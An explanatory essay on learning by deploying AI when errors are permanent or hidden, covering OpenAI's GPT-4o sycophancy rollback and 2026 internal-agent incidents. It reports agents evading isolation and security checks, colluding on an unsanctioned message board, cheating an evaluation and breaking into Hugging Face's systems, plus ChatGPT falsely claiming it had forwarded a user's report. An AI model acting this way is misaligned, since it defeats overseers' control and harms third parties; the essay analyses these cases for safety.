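# Learning by deploying when errors are permanent or hidden from the developer

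## What learning by deploying is and what it depends on

Learning by deploying is the practice of putting a technology into use before its makers know everything it will do, and relying on what goes wrong to improve it. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) call this iterative deployment. They release a system in steps and use what each step reveals to correct it before the next. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, counts it among its safety principles. The idea is much older than AI. Software firms try a new version on a small share of their customers, drug makers test on a few dozen volunteers before thousands of patients, and armies fix weapons already in the field. The method works well where people notice errors soon and can correct them easily. It is much harder to defend where an error kills someone, or where nobody able to correct the system learns of the error.

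The developer builds the system, the operator uses it, and the overseer has authority to check that use. Then there are the people on whom the system acts, who may hold none of these roles and may not know that the system exists. The loop runs as follows:

1. The developer releases the system to a limited group of operators, or for a limited set of tasks. A limited release meant to reveal errors before wider use is a pilot.
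2. Someone observes an error. The first sign may be a complaint, an alarm from an automatic monitor, an audit or an accident.
3. The developer traces the cause, which may lie in the system, in the data it received or in the way the operator used it.
4. The developer corrects the fault and gets the correction to every place where the system runs.
5. The developer widens the release to more people, to riskier tasks or to a more capable successor. If the developer must first show that some condition holds, that condition is a gate.

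The second step is the weak one. A developer who sees no errors moves on to wider release, even if the system is making errors that nobody reports. Without an independent check, the developer cannot tell whether errors are absent or just unreported.

Developers can learn from deployment within one version of a system, as access widens, or from one version to the next. Learning across versions is harder because the lessons of the old version have to carry over to the new one. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told *Fortune* reporter Beatrice Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and each differs little from the last, and that some of OpenAI's new systems may differ a great deal from its earlier ones (*OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, 2025).

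### OpenAI's case for it

OpenAI gave its reasons for learning by deploying in a 2023 statement on its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It argued that planning without real-world experience was very difficult, because most expert predictions about the field had been wrong. It preferred to release less powerful versions first and learn from their use, to avoid having only "one shot to get it right". It also expected a gradual transition to give the public and policymakers time to see the benefits and drawbacks and to put regulation in place while the stakes were still fairly low.

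One argument for learning by deploying is that the developer learns how the system fails. The other is that society gets time to adapt, which can happen even if the developer corrects nothing.

In the 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that the balance between the good and the harm of deployment could shift, in which case it would "significantly change our plans around continuous deployment". The harms it listed were help to malicious actors, social and economic disruption, and the acceleration of an unsafe race. It did not specify how much harm would prompt the change, but it did call for public standards on when a developer should stop a training run or pull a model from use, which would have provided something like a threshold.

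Two years later, OpenAI tied the argument to a view about the pace of progress in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). (Alignment is the work of making AI systems act as people intend.) The company said it had once expected AGI to arrive as a sudden jump. In that case, developers can learn little about the dangerous system from today's systems, and the best they can do is rehearse by treating today's systems with more caution than they need. OpenAI now sees progress as continuous, which would make learning from each system the best available way to prepare for the next. On this view, deployment helps safety.

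In the same statement, OpenAI conceded that lessons from earlier models or other training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. If a model's risks became unacceptable even when weighed against its benefits, OpenAI wrote, it might test the model in secure settings, deploy it in constrained environments, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. All of these options limit the first step of the loop, and the last takes the model out of the loop altogether.

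By 2026 OpenAI's chief executive was describing iterative deployment as one of several safety strategies. Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that there will be periods when AI developers and governments must make sure they have solved serious problems before going further. (He has also used the phrase "iterative deployment" for OpenAI's military work.) The company went further that September. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 2026) holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the sort used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI treats that standard as an aspiration.

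In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. This is decent evidence that the company will hold a model back for faults that its tests can find. Faults that appear only in use are a harder problem for iterative deployment, and cancelling a launch does not reveal them.

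David Robinson, the departing employee in Constantin's headline, thinks the balance has already shifted. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its framework for handling severe risks and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote in *The Atlantic* that "the time for trial and error is over" (quoted in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026). He argues that AI companies should work more like nuclear plants, with slow planning and enough layers of backup to keep one human mistake from leading to disaster. OpenAI replied that it does not let its models become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. The two sides are closer in principle than this exchange suggests, since OpenAI's 2025 statement already cites nuclear power and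 aerospace as models for layered defences. They differ on whether the layers must be in place before release or can be added when problems emerge.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI ran an early trial of the method with GPT-2, a language model that could write a few coherent paragraphs. People who took part disagree about what the trial showed. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model but withheld the full version, citing the danger of malicious use. It released a small version first, larger ones in May and August, and the complete model in November.

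In its 2025 statement, OpenAI presented this as an example of the outsized caution that comes with expecting a sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company who was closely involved in discussions about the release, objected publicly. In posts that Nolan quotes, Brundage argued that the release was fully consistent with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts thanked it for doing so. Brundage said none of this was based on a belief that AGI would come suddenly. Brundage worried more that if OpenAI treats its past caution as alarmism, the burden of proof will fall on anyone who wants to delay a future model, and the company will "just keep shipping" unless they have overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

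A year later, Altman wrote that the worry about GPT-2 was "misplaced" in retrospect, but that it led the company to discover iterative deployment. Altman thus accepted Brundage's point that the strategy began with the staged release, but still considered the fear behind that release a mistake.

Brundage is more convincing about what kind of release it was, but whether the worry was misplaced is harder to settle than Altman allows. No disaster followed, but a precaution against an unlikely harm can be reasonable even when the harm never comes. Misuse is also hard to detect, because a fake review or scam letter does not show which program wrote it. The dispute mostly leaves out that OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2, the numbers that make it run, which it did not do with ChatGPT. Once other people have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so each step of the 2019 release was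 permanent. The only control OpenAI gained by staging the release was the option not to take the next step.

### Reversibility and observability

Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can restore the situation that existed before an error, and how much effort and money that takes. It differs from rollback, which means withdrawing a system or restoring an earlier version. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can roll it back within hours. This stops new errors, but it doesn't help a user who has already followed bad medical advice or sent money to a fraudster because the chatbot described the offer as sound.

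Sometimes even rollback is impossible, as with published weights. More often it is possible but disruptive. For example, an operator who has dismissed the staff who did the work by hand cannot switch the system off and carry on as before.

Whether an error can be reversed depends on both the system and its use. A language model may draft a letter that someone reads before posting, where an error takes a minute to fix. The same model may summarise intelligence for an officer choosing a target, where an error may kill people. A developer who has spent two years learning from the letters knows something about the model's errors but almost nothing about dealing with their consequences in targeting.

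Observability is the chance that someone notices an error, traces it to its cause and reports it to a person able to correct it. All three must happen, so the chances multiply. Suppose operators notice half of a system's errors, correctly attribute half of those to the system and blame themselves for the rest, and report one in five of the errors they correctly attribute. The developer then hears of only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5% of the errors, even though the rate at each step looked tolerable.

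It also matters who can see the errors. The developer may have logs of everything the system produced but not know what was true or what happened next. The operator knows more about the setting but may be busy, trust the system, or have reasons to keep quiet. An overseer generally sees only what the developer and operator report. The people affected experience the harm directly but often can't tell that a computer was involved.

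A hospital tool shows how this can make some of a single system's errors visible and others invisible. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a model that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model looked accurate in Epic's internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and gave physicians many false alerts. One of its training inputs was whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics, which physicians use to treat sepsis, so in testing the model was partly relying on a diagnosis that someone had already made. The false alerts were hard for physicians to overlook. Missed cases are more dangerous but harder to notice, because the screen stays blank, as it does for a healthy patient. To find them, someone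 has to compare the tool's record with later diagnoses.

### How many errors come before the correction

These ideas allow a rough estimate. The detection lag is the time from an error's first occurrence to its recognition by someone able to act. The correction lag is the time from that recognition until the correction works everywhere the system is in use. Then:

errors before correction = error rate × uses per day × (detection lag + correction lag)

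Suppose a system makes one error in 10,000 uses and people use it 50,000 times a day, so it makes five errors a day. If the two lags add up to 4 days, 20 errors occur before the correction takes effect. If they add up to 60 days, 300 errors occur, even though the system is just as accurate.

The estimate assumes steady use, but use of a successful product grows. If it doubles every 30 days, the 60-day lag produces about 650 errors instead of 300. The estimate also counts all errors equally, though twenty wrongly identified targets are far worse than twenty misspelt names, so the count has to be combined with some judgement of how reversible each error is.

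The detection lag depends in turn on observability. If the developer hears of one error in 20, about 20 errors will occur, on average, before the first report arrives. At five errors a day that takes 4 days. If the developer hears of one in 300, it takes 60. (This is generous, since it supposes that one report is enough to convince anybody.)

Running a smaller pilot does not by itself reduce the number of errors expected before the first report. Suppose the developer cuts the release to 500 uses a day. Errors now come once every 20 days, and with one report for every 20 errors, the first report arrives after about 400 days. The expected number of errors before that report is still 20. The smaller release slows the harm and limits the errors that occur during the correction lag, but the developer has to monitor more closely to get a warning after fewer errors. For example, someone could check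 every output in the pilot, so that the first error is also the first report. A small pilot that is watched no more closely than the full release will mostly produce a long quiet period, which the developer may mistake for a good result.

### Hidden problems and partial fixes

The most direct criticism of learning by deploying comes from John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, who argued in 2022 that people worried about catastrophe from AI should focus on the cases where iteration fails. He accepts that when problems are easy to notice, customers complain, engineers file bug reports, and companies fix the product because doing so is profitable, without people concerned with safety having to organise it. The danger, he argues, comes from the problems this process misses, especially hidden ones, because people cannot iterate on a problem they cannot see.

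Wentworth's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rated well. The model improves when raters can recognise bad answers, but when they can't, they rate a convincing wrong answer as highly as a right one. This kind of correction can therefore remove the errors people notice and leave, or even favour, the ones they overlook.

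Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, replied that the argument sets up a false choice between a loop that works and a loop that fails. In Ngo's view, training from human feedback partly fixes problems and partly hides them. Iteration can work more or less well, and better techniques may take a developer past the threshold for an acceptable outcome. Finding particular failures early can also lead to better methods later. Wentworth first answered that relying on an iterative loop to align AGI would fail with probability close to 1. Wentworth later added that middle cases are rare, and that usually either ordinary commercial correction is enough or more rounds of it would not be. Ngo saw no grounds for such confidence, and the exchange contains none beyond analogies and intuition.

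Ngo and Wentworth could both be right about the same fix, as the estimate above shows. Suppose a system makes five errors a day and people report one in ten, so the developer receives a report every two days. A correction then halves the number of errors but makes the remaining ones harder to spot, so people report only one in a hundred. The system now makes 2.5 errors a day, and the developer receives a report every 40 days, a twentieth as often as before. Ngo can point to the real improvement, and Wentworth to a developer who, judging by the reports, believes the system makes a tenth as many errors as it does and who is about to widen its use.

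They disagree less about permanent harm. Iteration may eventually find a solution but need more tries than are available, and an irreversible catastrophe rules out further tries. Wentworth accepted that this limit, more than the speed of progress, is the real difficulty with needing to be right the first time. Acting on a malicious AI's advice just once could be enough to end iteration permanently.

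### Who has to prove what

A different objection concerns the burden of proof. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from superintelligent AI, published *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”*, a signed essay that speaks only for its author. OpenAI treats uncertainty as a reason to go ahead and learn, but the essay argues that if there is a decent chance that superintelligence would kill everyone, uncertainty is a reason to wait. It argues that theory and past observation are evidence too, and that if an experiment may well kill us, "we aren't obliged by scientific honor to run the experiment anyway". On this view, a company that believes its product could cause extinction has to show that it will not, rather than leaving the public to show that it will.

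The author also finds a gap in the argument from continuous progress. OpenAI expects the effects of AGI to begin within a few years, and the world after AGI to differ more from today's than today's does from that of the 1500s. Progress can be continuous, in that it follows a trend, and still be far too fast for anyone to adapt. The loop depends on how the time between steps compares with the two lags. If a developer needs 60 days to discover and fix a fault but releases a successor every 30, smooth progress will not help, because each new model goes out before the developer has found and fixed the faults in the last one.

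MIRI's argument is stronger the more permanent the harm is. When the harm is extinction, the argument is hard to rebut without rejecting its premises, and OpenAI's 2025 statement mentions the possibility of "irrecoverable loss of human thriving" but doesn't really offer a rebuttal. When the harm is a chatbot's irritating tone, the argument is very weak, because the company can withdraw the model and nobody is much worse off. Most uses fall between these cases, and waiting has some value but delays the benefits of using the system.

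Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the dangerous cases will come as fast as either side supposes. They argue that AI methods may be invented quickly, but that adoption has been very slow in fields where errors can do serious harm. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals by predicting their behaviour, such as criminal risk scoring. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. They think safety is a major reason for the slow adoption, because it is hard to anticipate how a complex model will behave in every condition, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration also impose limits.

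They illustrate this by comparing AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero improved by playing against itself and surpassed the best human chess players within hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the technology. That loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the one before. So iterative deployment can work in a high-stakes field if someone keeps the steps small enough.

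The tendency the essay describes has a cause that may be absent. Companies were slow to deploy cars because crashes are public and the companies answer for them. A nurse or an analyst can type a question into a general-purpose language model without any separate approval. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that availability is different from use, and they cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024 while it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. That is a fair point about economic effects, but it is less reassuring about permanent errors, since even a rare use can be fatal. Slow adoption does not make errors visible either, as the sepsis tool shows. Narayanan and Kapoor say that society can and must regulate new high-stakes uses as they arise, and they do not claim that caution will appear on its own. Their example is the curbs on automated trading,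 which were introduced after the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010 had already done its damage.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are plain, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

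Iterative deployment is meant to avoid the dilemma by providing the knowledge earlier, while change is still easy, as OpenAI hopes to do by learning while the stakes are low. But the two lags tend to move in opposite directions as use widens. With more users, more errors occur each day, so the first report comes sooner. Correction takes longer, because it has to reach more places and more operators have built their work around the existing system. The best time to correct an error is therefore often before enough people have encountered it for anyone to report it.

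Collingridge emphasized keeping the ability to change a technology even after it has spread, rather than better forecasting, which he did not think would solve this problem. He preferred designs whose errors people can discover quickly and correct easily. For a developer who works in steps, this means keeping a way to go back while widening use, before anyone knows whether it will be needed. Examples include keeping the old version, retaining staff who know the manual procedure, and having a contract that allows withdrawal.

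## The ChatGPT update withdrawn within days, April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them to an absurd degree. Users complained publicly, and OpenAI restored an earlier version within days. Conditions for learning by deploying were unusually good in this case, because anyone with an account could see the fault and OpenAI could replace the model for everyone.

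The model was GPT-4o, the default in ChatGPT. OpenAI first explained what had happened on 29 April, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, which put the number of ChatGPT users at 500 million a week. (Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.) In a longer explanation on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admitted that besides flattering people, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) later reconstructed the episode for *The New York Times* in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

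### How the update passed its tests

To make such an update, OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on examples of ideal answers, and then applies reinforcement learning, using a set of reward signals to score the model's answers. The signals represent different qualities, such as whether an answer is correct, safe or liked by users. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

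In an invented example, an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 5 and 9. If approval counts for a fifth of the total, the honest answer scores 7.2 overall and the flattering one 5.8. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores 7 and the honest one 6, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal has changed. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The new signal and several other changes, including ones to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, had together weakened the influence of the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

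Before release, the combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of ability and behaviour. The safety tests could block a launch but mostly concerned malicious users, and none of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, a version that employees called HH was the clear winner among the candidates. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

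Some expert testers who talked to the model at length before launch told OpenAI that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the numbers were good, a decision it has since called "the wrong call".

OpenAI's account and the *Times* investigation differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, someone at OpenAI had identified the error as sycophancy before release, but nobody with authority acted on it.

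The A/B test was a pilot, but it measured user approval, which was the wrong measure because the model's fault was that it was too sycophantic. An even more sycophantic model would have scored higher, at least until users tired of the praise. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made OpenAI more confident in its mistake. Wentworth warned of something close to this, a correction process that rewards the errors people fail to recognise.

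### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. ChatGPT's most vocal users hated it immediately. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

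OpenAI wrote that by Sunday, April 27, it was clear the model was not behaving as the company expected. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. The detection lag was therefore about three days and the correction lag about two, with a partial fix within hours.

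The public found in a weekend what the trial had missed, probably because they used different evidence. OpenAI looked mainly at overall figures from the trial, such as the share of answers that users liked, and a single ridiculous reply barely changes those figures. After release, people posted whole answers online, where others could easily recognise a ridiculous reply as a fault and try the same question.

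The three-day figure also understates how long detection took, because it counts from release. Some users had already encountered the fault during the trial, and testers had sensed it then. OpenAI has not said when the trial began, so the full delay is unknown.

### What OpenAI changed in its release process

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality faults, as reasons to block a launch. It would act on testers' judgement even when A/B results looked good, so a warning like the one it ignored in April could block a launch. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch review, sometimes let volunteers try a version before general release, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

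OpenAI also drew the wider lesson that people had begun to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it wrote it had not seen as much a year earlier. This is the best argument that the company learned something from deployment, since no laboratory test can show how the public's habits will change.

OpenAI could have learned most of the rest without a release. A researcher had identified the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic, a competitor, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy. Personal reliance on chatbots also had a precedent. In 2020 people were falling in love with the chatbots of Replika, a company that used OpenAI's technology, and Gretchen Krueger, then on OpenAI's policy research staff, found that the technology sometimes answered questions about suicidal thoughts with disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger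 told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

It is also unclear how well the new gate works under commercial pressure. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, warned staff that the company was under its greatest competitive pressure yet. A memo linked to the warning set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year, and daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won.

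### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI returned users to what it called "an earlier version with more balanced behavior". This version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, GG was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of those updates. OpenAI kept GG because it was better than older versions at mathematics, science and coding.

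In March, before the update, Altman and other executives received a wave of odd emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. But the company's investigators were then searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. Nobody was searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so OpenAI did not see how common conversations like those in the emails were.

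The main correction came in August, when OpenAI made a new model, GPT-5, the default. It was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University and the nonprofit Common Sense Media compared it with GPT-4o and found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. The two faults therefore have very different lags:

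| | The April update | Milder sycophancy in earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| First in use | 24 April 2025 | March 2025 or before |
| Recognition | 27 April | Late April |
| Correction | 29 April | August, with GPT-5 |
| Detection lag | About 3 days | About a month, or more |
| Correction lag | About 2 days | More than 3 months |

The correction may not have been complete even by August. theinnovationattorney reports in *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* that OpenAI did not retire several variants of GPT-4o until February 2026. If those variants kept some of the fault, the correction took more than nine months to reach everyone.

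Given the lag estimate, GG's milder fault may have done more harm in total because it lasted longer. Suppose, with invented rates, that each week the April update led one user in a million into a serious decision they would not otherwise have made. With 500 million weekly users, that is about 70 people a day, or nearly 300 in the four days between full release and full rollback. If GG did the same at a tenth of the rate, its total after the rollback would pass 300 in early June and keep growing until August.

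The fault also became harder to correct because some users liked it. After the switch to GPT-5, users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. By mid-October Altman had decided to accommodate them. He said that OpenAI had been able to mitigate the serious mental health problems, and customers could again choose a friendlier personality. Users' affection alone had the effect that Collingridge's dilemma usually attributes to the machinery and institutions that grow up around a technology.

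### What the lawsuits allege

The rollback did not help people who had already acted on the withdrawn version's advice, and OpenAI has not reported any attempt to find and warn them.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Some of the survivors and families have sued. In February 2026 a judge brought 12 suits together in the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). By December the number had reached 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

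Most of the allegations concern the design of the product over many months. Lawyers for the first plaintiffs told the court that all eight of the original cases involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025, but the update came out well into that month. One of the eight concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and killed himself in April. Lawdragon (2026) places his death a little under three weeks before OpenAI's first statement on sycophancy, so he probably died before the update came out. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o confirmed the plaintiff's belief that he was Jesus Christ, in conversations that reached a crisis on 28 March. If these dates are right, the April update cannot have caused the harm in either case.

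Two complaints do name the update. The first comes from Kristie Carrier, whose 24-year-old daughter Alice killed herself at the start of July 2025, about nine weeks after the rollback. In Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), she alleges that ChatGPT had responded appropriately when Alice mentioned suicide in 2024, that successive updates made it more sycophantic, and that the April update "dialed up" this tendency and deepened Alice's attachment. Carrier's lawyers illustrate the new tone with an exchange from 21 April, three days before the release began. Unless Alice was in the trial group, that answer came from an older version. This weakens the claim about the update but fits the broader claim that GPT-4o was already sycophantic.

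The other is Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner who alleges that ChatGPT drew him into a delusion in May 2025, after the rollback. According to Tech Justice Law Project's *Allan Brooks v. OpenAI Amended Complaint* (2025), ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a mathematical theory that could break the encryption protecting global payments, and urged him to warn the authorities. He spent more than 300 hours on the theory in 21 days and asked ChatGPT over 50 times whether any of this was real. The delusion ended when he described the same ideas to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that the chance they were true was close to zero. He alleges that his career, finances and relationships had already suffered by then. His lawyers cite the April update mainly to argue that withdrawing it did not solve the problem.

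Brooks also asked ChatGPT to alert OpenAI's safety staff to the fault, and it replied that it was passing the conversation on for review. His lawyers say this was false. If they are right, an affected user noticed the error, traced it correctly and believed he had reported it to the developer, but the report never arrived. The people who mocked the cereal café answer did not have this problem because they complained to one another in public, but they were also the people least likely to be harmed by the answer.

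Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on broader claims in October 2026, following Florida in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states accuse the company of presenting harmful products as safe, and cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged.

When seven plaintiffs filed cases against it in November 2025, OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing the filings, the Associated Press reported. After the Raine family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis. When several states began investigating harm to users in 2026, the company told Fortune (2026) that it took the states' concerns seriously and already had measures to protect customers.

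Causation will be hard to prove. OpenAI has reported that 0.07% of users in a sample from after GPT-5's release showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 560,000 people, but some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT. A better test would compare how often such conversations occurred under HH, under GG and under older versions, among similar users. OpenAI holds the conversations and is best placed to run that comparison, but neither of its accounts of the update includes one.

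## OpenAI's internal agents, May to August 2026

Learning by deploying should be easiest inside the developer's own company, where the users are colleagues, the developer holds all the records, and it can stop the system without consulting a customer. OpenAI did this twice in the summer of 2026, both times with agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. In one case, staff found faults that tests had missed and corrected them before widening access. In the other, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated broke into another company's systems. OpenAI took nine days to find out, although some of its staff had seen warning signs in May.

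### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the successful case. OpenAI had designed a model to work unsupervised for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let staff use the model on a limited scale, under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes got around it.

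One task came from a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to post on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. After about an hour, the model got around its isolation and posted there. On another task, it tried to obtain solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and wrote in its reasoning that it was evading a security check. To explain this behavior, OpenAI said that each step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something nobody would approve.

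OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long sessions, so it trained this model to do better. It also built a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it, and gave users a clearer view of what the model was doing. When engineers replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion in the several weeks before it published its account on 20 July.

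OpenAI fairly credits iterative deployment for this result, since limited use revealed faults that its tests had missed, and the company corrected them before giving more people access. The replay is the weakest part of the evidence. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same failures, so catching them again is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones. OpenAI also noted that the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour, which makes a small set of replays harder to interpret. The company gave no dates for the first failure, the pause or the return, so nobody outside it can calculate the time between these events.

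Even here, one consequence was permanent. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it. One of those entries came from an Anthropic model that another company was testing on the contest. The leak did no obvious harm, and the contest probably benefited. But if OpenAI's model had posted someone's medical records, OpenAI could not have undone that leak either.

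### From the first message to the shutdown

The second case began while OpenAI was training several research models by reinforcement learning. In many of these runs, the agents had no permission to use the internet or communicate with one another. On 12 May an agent left a note on a shared internal service, asking other agents for a file it lacked for its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board.

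The later events took place mostly during ExploitGym, an evaluation that measures how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI ran it with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
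|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent posts the first message |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at around this time an internal team sees an agent using the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity takes the shared service down, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
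| 6 July | OpenAI brings a rebuilt service online |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems and copy data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion, without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about activity on OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation, and responders begin stopping the evaluation |
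| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down a remaining version from the same family |

The model mainly responsible was an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part, again with reduced safeguards.

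The agents were trying to pass the evaluation. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. Agents that could not solve them looked for ways to cheat, and went to Hugging Face because it might host useful material.

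About 1,200 agents used the second message board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

### The lags

From the first message to the shutdown of the last version, 78 days passed. How they divide into detection and correction depends on who counts as able to act:

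| Who first recognised the error | Detection lag | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|
| The internal team, about 26 May | 14 days | 64 days |
| The on-call responders, 27 June | 46 days | 32 days |
| The responders to the alert of 19 July | 68 days | 10 days |

If the team in May could have stopped the runs, OpenAI detected the problem fairly soon but was extremely slow to correct it. If only the responders of 19 July could have stopped them, OpenAI was slow to detect the problem and then corrected it reasonably quickly. The middle row is probably the fairest, because the responders of 27 June had found the message board and connected it to the evaluation, and someone then decided to let the evaluation continue. Agents entered Hugging Face's systems two weeks later.

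All three rows count the shutdown of the research model's family as the correction. This is generous, because OpenAI did not withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol. The correction for that model is better isolation and monitoring, which OpenAI was still putting in place in late August.

Agents first extracted secret information from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. OpenAI's alert came eight days later, and connecting it to the intrusion took another day. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so it took two to five days, less time than OpenAI.

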